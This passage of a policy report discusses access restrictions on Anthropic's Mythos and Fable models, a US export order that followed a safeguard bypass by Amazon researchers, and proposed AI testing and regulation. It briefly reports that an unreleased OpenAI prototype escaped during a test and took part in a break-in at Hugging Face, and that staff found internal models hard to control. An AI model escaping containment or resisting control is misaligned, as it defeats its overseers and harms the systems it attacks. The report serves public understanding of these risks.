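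Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern. It later explained that the government had acted after learning that Amazon researchers had got past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this exposed nothing dangerous, because weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws. If so, taking Fable 5 offline denied attackers only what they could get elsewhere. Anthropic ran the tests behind this argument itself, though it reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government.

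The order was a blunt way to deal with the risk, whatever that risk was, because nationality is a poor guide to whether someone will misuse a model. Its terms covered a Canadian hospital but not an American criminal. The order also applied to Mythos 5, so Glasswing partners lost their newest defensive tool three days after getting it. Anthropic said its other models were unaffected, so some partners may have been able to keep using Mythos Preview.

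On 26 June, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic's work with the government had "yielded significant progress" and allowed the company to restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". Wingrove and Metz (2026) report in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that the letter left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. The department lifted those on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Lutnick said his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

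The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the controls ended after Anthropic made security commitments. Anthropic promised officials earlier access to test its most advanced models and their safeguards before release. It also agreed to tell the government quickly about significant safeguard failures and to provide staff and computing power for joint research. A new classifier blocked the researchers' technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocked more harmless programming requests.

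Anthropic also began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google for judging how serious such failures are. It would score a bypass on four points:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond what existing tools can do
- how many different harmful tasks it works for
- how much effort an attacker needs to turn it into a real attack
- how easily other people could discover it

If Anthropic's tests were right, the June finding would score low on the first point. A shared scale might have prevented the shutdown, but only if the government had trusted Anthropic's scoring, so independent testing matters more than the scale.

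The legal basis for the order is doubtful. Mayer Brown notes that the Commerce Department had issued three opinions, the latest in 2014, concluding that using software remotely through the cloud was not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests it didn't already have that power. One Anthropic customer with employees in Canada went to court to overturn the order. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes the use of export law as unprecedented.

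The effects went beyond Anthropic. In late June, at the government's request, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners. For a short time, American officials were deciding who could use the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI, two competitors, without a law written for the purpose. Anthropic said it supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

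### From invitation to application

After June, Anthropic found ways to let more defenders benefit from Mythos without giving everyone unrestricted use of it. On 21 August it made Mythos 5 available in Claude Security, its tool for scanning code, and said it would soon add the model to other companies' defence products. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access to More Defenders* reported that business customers' scans now ran on Mythos 5. Through this tool, a company could have the stronger model check its own code.

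Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* also announced a $35 million fund for open-source security, almost nine times the cash Anthropic gave in April. The increase made sense because by then maintainers had far more reports than they could handle.

On 6 October, Anthropic replaced the invitation-only system with an application process. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three levels of access for security teams, depending on their work. All three include Mythos 5.1 and relax the filters that block cyber requests. Existing Glasswing members move to the Specialized Access level. The verification programme previously served security professionals using Anthropic's less powerful models. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) also describes the change as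 an expansion for vetted professionals.

Letting organisations apply is fairer than inviting them, since they no longer have to wait for Anthropic to notice them. But it makes defenders more dependent on the company's decision. Anthropic's public models block most cyber work, so a security tester whose application fails can't simply use Fable instead. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November, it kept the same arrangement and invited biomedical researchers to apply through a separate programme.

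OpenAI was also moving toward restricted access. In September it said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cyber ability and that only trusted testers would get its strongest cyber functions at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Vetted access, once a special measure for Mythos, had become a normal way to release such models.

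The extra time gained by restricting access probably helped well-staffed companies, but much of the open-source code they rely on remained unrepaired. On 8 October, Anthropic (2026) conceded that although Glasswing partners had uncovered many vulnerabilities, "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". At the average pace between May and November, Anthropic would have known of only about 370 patches for open-source flaws on 14 August, when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. Companies that own their code did better, as Mozilla had shown with Firefox.

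Anthropic offered its models, threat research and on-site engineers to the operators of power grids, water systems and transport networks. These systems are often hard to update, so finding more flaws in them would do little good without people to fix them.

### Models that never leave the company

By August, Anthropic also had a model, called "Model 2", that it used heavily for programming and other internal work but didn't plan to offer to defenders or anyone else. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company as saying that it routinely trains exploratory models without intending to release them. The decision not to release Model 2 therefore doesn't prove that Anthropic was holding back a product out of fear.

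*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published in November, suggested that fear was becoming a reason to restrict access. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely, because the models had been difficult or impossible to control in tests. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

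The two dozen sources were anonymous and too few to show how common these doubts are among thousands of staff. But they could know about test results that the public can't see, which makes their concern hard to dismiss. OpenAI told Mills that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had delayed a recent model's training to improve security.

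Some of the people Mills interviewed favoured keeping future models for internal use. Anthropic's spokesperson objected, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and the July break-in at Hugging Face supports this. One of the models involved was an unreleased OpenAI prototype that escaped during a test. Withholding a model from customers reduces the risk that they will misuse it, but not the risk that the model will attack on its own.

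Internal use also lacks the main benefit of the April plan, Glasswing, which gave partners outside Anthropic a chance to repair their software before attackers caught up. If a company keeps its best model to itself, outside defenders get no such chance, while the company can still use the model for its own research.

### Who should decide

Amodei had told the Financial Times that sole control of this technology would be too dangerous, and he presented Glasswing as a way to share it. But Glasswing shared only the use of the model, not control over it, because Anthropic chose the partners, set the terms and could end their access.

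Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos cybersecurity capabilities require urgent international cooperation*, reports that the Bank of England pressed Anthropic to admit British banks to the programme, and that European regulators and executives complained that they had no access. Organisations spent two months lobbying for access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Selection by lobbying would tend to favour the wrong organisations, because a bank that can lobby Anthropic is probably better able to defend itself than a small hospital that can't.

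Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner whose research helped create modern AI, objected that "private individuals are deciding the fate of infrastructure for everyone else". He asked about the companies and countries that Anthropic had left out. Bengio wants a public agency to oversee the development and release of advanced AI, with international commitments that include China. He does not argue for unrestricted release, and he thinks powerful open models could be even more dangerous than Mythos.

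Alastair MacGibbon, Australia's former e-safety commissioner, met Anthropic's representatives in Sydney in April. He told reporters that Anthropic was "right about the problem, but wrong about the solution", because letting it choose who received information would leave systems everywhere exposed. He wanted the Australian government to bring together infrastructure operators, security firms and AI developers, and to insist on early access for local organisations. His complaint is more practical than Bengio's, since an Australian water company needs the tool before an attack regardless of who has the authority to grant access.

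A third objection is that restriction is the wrong priority. *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), from the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, argues that limits on access give a few companies and agencies too much power and draw money away from repairing weak systems. It notes that the Trump administration had proposed cutting $700 million from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, for 2027. It also warns that countries that can lose access to American models overnight may turn to Chinese ones. The article concedes that a temporary limit may have been right for Mythos, but it opposes limits as a permanent policy.

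The June order complicates Bengio's proposal. It put a government in control of access and cut off all foreigners, leaving them worse off than under Anthropic's own rules. A national agency answers to one country's voters and may care little about hospitals elsewhere. The international commitments Bengio calls for could in principle address this problem, but negotiating them would take far longer than the few months before rivals were likely to catch up.

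Anthropic can fairly reply that somebody had to decide in April who got access. No public body had a process ready for that decision, and releasing the model to everyone would have given it to attackers and defenders on the same day. Organisations outside the programme also benefited. A bank in Sydney that runs browsers and operating systems made by Glasswing partners is safer once those partners fix their products and the bank installs the updates. This partly answers MacGibbon, but those updates do not fix flaws in code that the bank wrote itself.

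The reply justifies Anthropic's first decision better than its later ones. By October, the company had had six months to hand the choice to someone else, or at least to share it. In its April announcement, it had suggested that an independent body, with members from government and business, might be ideal for this kind of work. Instead, Anthropic expanded its own verification programme. It gave the government a larger part in testing before release, but applicants still depend on the company's judgement.

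The Stimson Center is right that restricting access can't replace repairs, but the two are compatible. Limiting access for a few months costs little public money, and the time is useful if governments spend it patching software and replacing old systems. A company or government may treat the limit as the solution, however, and commercial interests add to that danger. OpenAI and Anthropic have both warned policymakers about powerful open-weight models, and Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) notes that companies selling closed models stand to benefit from greater scrutiny of open ones.

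The dispute over access to Mythos Preview is much less urgent now that anyone can download GLM-5.3. But the same dispute will return whenever a company has a model well ahead of anything the public can use, and by November both Anthropic and OpenAI had one.

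## Regulating AI like cars and aeroplanes

At lunch in April, Amodei wanted safety tests for AI to be mandatory and suggested that a third party, such as the industry-backed Frontier Model Forum, could set common standards. In June his company turned the idea into a legislative proposal. *Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework*, which Anthropic (2026) wrote mainly with the US government in mind, would apply to companies that train models with more than 10^25 calculations. A company would also have to earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These companies would have to:

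- test their models for the four dangers in Amodei's June essay, which include cyberattacks, and publish a summary
- publish an assessment of their overall risk at least every six months
- report serious safety incidents to a government agency within 15 days of discovering them
- regularly give an independent evaluator access to their most capable models, and let the evaluator publish its own view

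The agency could fine a company, stop it releasing more models until it corrected a violation or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. Anthropic offers these powers as options for lawmakers and suggests limits on them, such as making the agency go to court first.

### How cars and aircraft get approved

In the United States, the manufacturer certifies that a car meets federal safety standards, and no government agency has to approve it before it goes on sale. The road-safety agency then buys some cars to check them and can order a recall if it finds a dangerous defect. In European countries, an authority must approve each type of car before anyone can sell it.

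Aircraft face tighter control. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) examines a new design and the results of its ground and flight tests before issuing a certificate. This usually takes years. The FAA must also approve the manufacturer's production system, each finished aircraft and any major design change. If a serious fault appears later, the agency can ground every aircraft of that type.

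Amodei names the FAA as his model, but Anthropic's framework is closer to the American system for cars. Under the framework, developers test their own AI models and publish the results, an outsider reviews them from time to time, and the agency steps in if something is wrong. Its recommended rules don't require a certificate before each release.

The car system depends on recalls. Anthropic showed in June that it could withdraw a closed model from every customer at once, which is much faster than recalling a car. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, so any useful check has to come before release, as it does for aircraft.

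### Where AI differs from a car

Like cars and aeroplanes, AI is useful but can do great harm if badly made, and testers can measure many of its dangerous abilities before the public gets it. AISI did this with Mythos 5 before its June release. The comparison is limited, though, because brake tests have a pass mark and there is no agreed score at which a model becomes too good at hacking to sell.

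Deliberate misuse is a bigger difference between AI and cars. Car standards deal mainly with accidents, and societies rely on criminal law to deter people from using cars as weapons. The main fear about Mythos was that attackers would use it. The skill that helps them also helps defenders, so an engineer can't just remove it like a faulty part. Testers have to judge how well the safeguards keep attackers out, and their results depend on how hard they try to break through. Outside testers found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5, but Amazon researchers got past some of its safeguards. Airport security may be a better comparison than a crash test, because it also faces people who study it and adapt.

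A car is also slow and expensive to copy, whereas anyone who has a model's weights can copy them as often as they like. One unsafe release can therefore spread around the world before a regulator reacts. A country would also find it harder to keep out a file than to refuse landing rights to an uncertified aircraft.

AI also changes much faster than aircraft. Anthropic went from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5.2 in 216 days, with two other versions in between. A report every six months could miss a generation, which may be why the framework also requires new documentation whenever a company releases a materially more capable model. Even a single version can become more capable if its user lets it use more computing power, as AISI found when it raised the token limit in its tests. A certificate would therefore have to specify how much computing power the testers had allowed.

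Aviation rules do cover the risks of testing, which a check at release would miss, because manufacturers need permission for test flights as well as for sales. Testing AI models also carries risks. The break-in at Hugging Face, for example, began in one of OpenAI's internal tests. Anthropic's framework partly covers these risks by requiring risk reports to include internal models that are substantially riskier than the public ones.

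### The first month after Mythos

On 20 March, less than three weeks before the Mythos announcement, the White House published a plan for AI legislation that would largely leave American companies alone. GZERO Media's *Could Mythos prompt Trump admin U-turn on AI regulation?* describes how quickly the mood changed. On 10 April, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell hastily called in finance leaders to discuss the threat to banks. A week later, Amodei met the administration, which became much friendlier to Anthropic in public. It had earlier labelled the company a "supply chain risk", a move widely seen as punishment for refusing to let the Pentagon use Claude without restrictions.

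Canada's finance minister, François-Philippe Champagne, said finance ministers also discussed Mythos at length at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Washington that month. He compared it to the closing of the Strait of Hormuz, but said of the strait that "we know where it is and we know how large it is". Browne reported that the European Central Bank had begun asking banks about their digital safeguards.

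On 5 May, the day of Amodei's appearance with Jamie Dimon, CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Anthropic and OpenAI had signed similar agreements with its predecessor in August 2024, and MeriTalk reports that CAISI had since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. The new agreements let the government test models before and after release. Developers may supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. Testing these versions is valuable because filters can hide what a model can do, as they did with GPT-5.5 on ExploitGym.

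None of these responses created a binding duty for AI developers. The meetings in Washington produced no rules. The European Central Bank can require the euro area's largest banks, which it supervises, to answer its questions, but it has no such power over Anthropic. The CAISI agreements came closest to the check that Amodei wanted, but they were voluntary.

GZERO Media also reported that Kevin Frazier of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, expected the government to start requiring safety measures before release. It reported that Louise Marie Hurel of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, thought a federal rule limiting releases was unlikely.

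### A voluntary system that companies may not be able to refuse

The first formal step was an executive order on 2 June. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House had postponed a nearly identical order in late May, after inviting AI executives to the signing. The signed order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), told officials to develop a classified test of AI models' cyber ability. The director of the National Security Agency would use the test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".

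Developers of these models could then volunteer to give the government access for up to 30 days before any other trusted partner, and to choose those partners together with officials. The May draft had allowed 90 days, while some in the industry had wanted 14, according to an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR Group, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The order says that nothing in this part authorises mandatory licensing.

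It also created a clearinghouse to coordinate searches for software flaws, confirm the findings and decide which patches are most urgent. This may do more than model testing to reduce the backlog of unpatched flaws that Mythos had exposed, if people have time to write the patches.

The Commerce Department's order of 12 June was binding, but it covered only two models and lasted 18 days. A senior official blamed the order on Anthropic's "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). It probably made the voluntary system harder for developers to refuse, because they had all now seen the government take a rival's product off the market.

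Two people quoted in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) said that by mid-July the administration was deciding which companies could use the newest models. A White House official denied that the administration approved releases. Later that month, Hess (2026) wrote in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* that the review process, the definition of a frontier model and whether the scheme was truly voluntary were still open questions.

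The administration had still not published its framework by mid-October. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, calls it a de facto licensing system and asks whether it stops developers from sharing models with other governments. If it does, the public could lose much evidence, because Britain's AISI has produced many of the best outside tests of Mythos and its rivals.

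At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a four-point "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with the White House. The promises include independent audits and stronger internal controls, but they appear to be morally rather than legally binding (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

In early December, the companies agreed deadlines for these promises. By 31 December, each should have a team monitoring model safety, an external auditor and a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and should aim to have had an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor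 model safety’*).

Hurel has therefore been right about the law so far, while practice has moved closer to what Frazier expected. Some American developers have binding duties, but only under state law. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws, with Anthropic's support, that require developers to disclose safety information. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that modest state rules, which match what companies already do, have become law while the toughest proposals have failed.

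### Bills in Congress

In early June, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft House bill that would have paused state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would also have required twice-yearly audits of the leading developers, but House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). In October, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, proposed principles that included a federal role in testing.

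By 4 December, Congress had three more ambitious proposals. All would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. The table follows the comparison by Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*:

| Bill | Who tests the models | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
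| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet government standards, with tests before internal use as well as before release |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Developers need approval before each release |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards |

MONITOR is the closest to aircraft certification. SAFE is the only one with formal support from both parties, and Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest. SAFE would let CAISI limit how fast a company's models improve, which goes well beyond anything in Anthropic's framework. But most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law, so even if Congress had passed it on 4 December, they would not apply until June 2028, more than two years after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

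### "A DMV for AI"

David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, is the best-known opponent of Amodei's plan. In August he called this kind of regulator "a DMV for AI", after the state motor-vehicle offices that Americans associate with long queues. He argued that models would wait for approval while Chinese developers carried on without such rules. He also accused Amodei of seeking regulatory capture through rules so demanding that only Anthropic could easily follow them. *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (Kahn, 2026) reports the exchange.

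Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down the biggest developers and favour smaller ones. Its framework supports this claim, because it would exempt a start-up with $100 million in revenue and a similar research budget. Kahn adds that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food-safety rules. That shows regulation and competition can coexist, but it doesn't answer the complaint about queues, because very few people can test a model like Mythos, while many can inspect a kitchen.

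The delay need not be long, however. Anthropic's staff used an early version of Mythos Preview for 42 days before partners got the model, so a 30-day government review, unlike a 90-day one, could have fitted into that time without delaying the launch. Developers can also train their next model while officials examine the last one. At worst, a 30-day review would use up one month of the American lead, which AISI estimated in July at four to seven months. That is a real loss, but a much smaller one than Sacks implies.

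The administration's record also weakens his case. Its opposition to formal licensing has led to a system in which companies may still have to wait for officials, but under rules the public can't read. A well-connected company can influence private decisions more easily than decisions made under published standards with a right of appeal. Anthropic's framework calls for consistent treatment and quick judicial review.

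Sacks has a stronger argument when he warns against concentrating power. In a post that Kahn quotes, he wrote that Amodei "believes frontier AI is too powerful to distribute", while his own side fears putting so much power in one place. A regulator that can block releases could favour its friends, and the June order showed how suddenly a government can cut off access. Amodei shares some of this worry. In his essay, he asks for protection against political favouritism and would let the regulator block releases only over four specific risks.

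### Whether companies can pay their own judge

The Frontier Model Forum, which Amodei suggested at lunch, depends on funding from the companies whose products it would judge. Such a body has good access to expertise, but also a reason to set standards that its funders can already meet.

The Boeing 737 MAX shows how aviation-style regulation can fail. The FAA let Boeing's own employees do much of the safety checking on the aircraft, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. A congressional investigation later criticised conflicts of interest in this arrangement. The FAA had the legal power to refuse the aircraft a certificate, but it relied too heavily on Boeing to report safety problems.

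By August, Amodei supported a body like FINRA, the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers (Ma, 2026, *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*). FINRA's members pay for it, but it can fine or expel them, and a government agency supervises it. It is much stronger than a forum that only writes standards, because a firm can't leave without giving up most of its business. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, would go further, arguing that the government should do the testing at first, hand it over to approved private firms only gradually, and always keep the authority to act when those firms fail.

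Anthropic's framework warns of "evaluator shopping", in which companies seek out the least demanding evaluator. It suggests that agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random, with funding that could come from the government or a common industry fund. Random assignment seems the most important of these ideas, because an evaluator can take industry money and stay independent if no single company can choose or dismiss it. Under the White House's December deadlines, by contrast, each company hires its own auditor.

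There is also a shortage of evaluators. Anthropic admits that a mature system of independent testing doesn't exist yet. OpenAI had published a rival plan eight days before Anthropic's. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises OpenAI's plan for describing the overriding of state laws in far more detail than the methods and institutions needed for testing. Governments could require tests fairly quickly, but training enough people to run them would take longer.

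### What testing would do to open-weight models

The July dispute over open-weight models began with reports that American officials might ban companies from using Chinese models. Axios reported that the administration had also considered sanctions on Chinese developers accused of distillation. Many people assumed that Anthropic, which had not signed the industry's letter defending open weights, wanted a ban.

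Amodei denied it in a statement published by Anthropic. He called open-weight models without dangerous abilities "a public good" and argued that a ban on American businesses would not stop criminals, who would ignore it. He supported tighter controls on chip exports, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed. He also rejected the letter's claim that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers.

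The denial is narrowly accurate, but the same tests could still affect open-weight and closed models very differently. Under Anthropic's framework, the agency could act if a model posed a significant risk of catastrophe "even taking active safeguards into account". A closed model with dangerous hacking skills might pass because its developer can filter requests and ban customers. An open-weight model with the same skills would probably fail because anyone can strip out its safeguards. The most capable open-weight models could therefore become illegal to release even if no law mentioned open weights.

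Amodei would let the tests decide that, and he points to research on training methods that might make open models safer. If an open model is more dangerous, it is reasonable to treat it differently, just as regulators treat a car differently if its maker can't recall it. But supporters of open weights have good reason to be nervous, because Moonshot tried to limit the hacking skills of Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing it, and the model kept most of them.

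Anthropic's thresholds create the opposite problem, because they would exempt a developer that earns and spends less than the framework's limits even if its model were as dangerous as Mythos. That is hard to reconcile with Amodei's call to test every sufficiently capable model. Anthropic says that a threshold based on a model's ability may make sense later. Such a threshold would close the gap, but it would also cover some of the small companies that Amodei cites in his answer to Sacks.

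American law also has little power over developers in Beijing. Amodei accepts that testing would work only if it were global and the Chinese government took part. He thinks limited cooperation against biological weapons is possible because an epidemic would threaten China too. Agreement on hacking looks harder because governments use cyberattacks themselves and can aim them at other countries.
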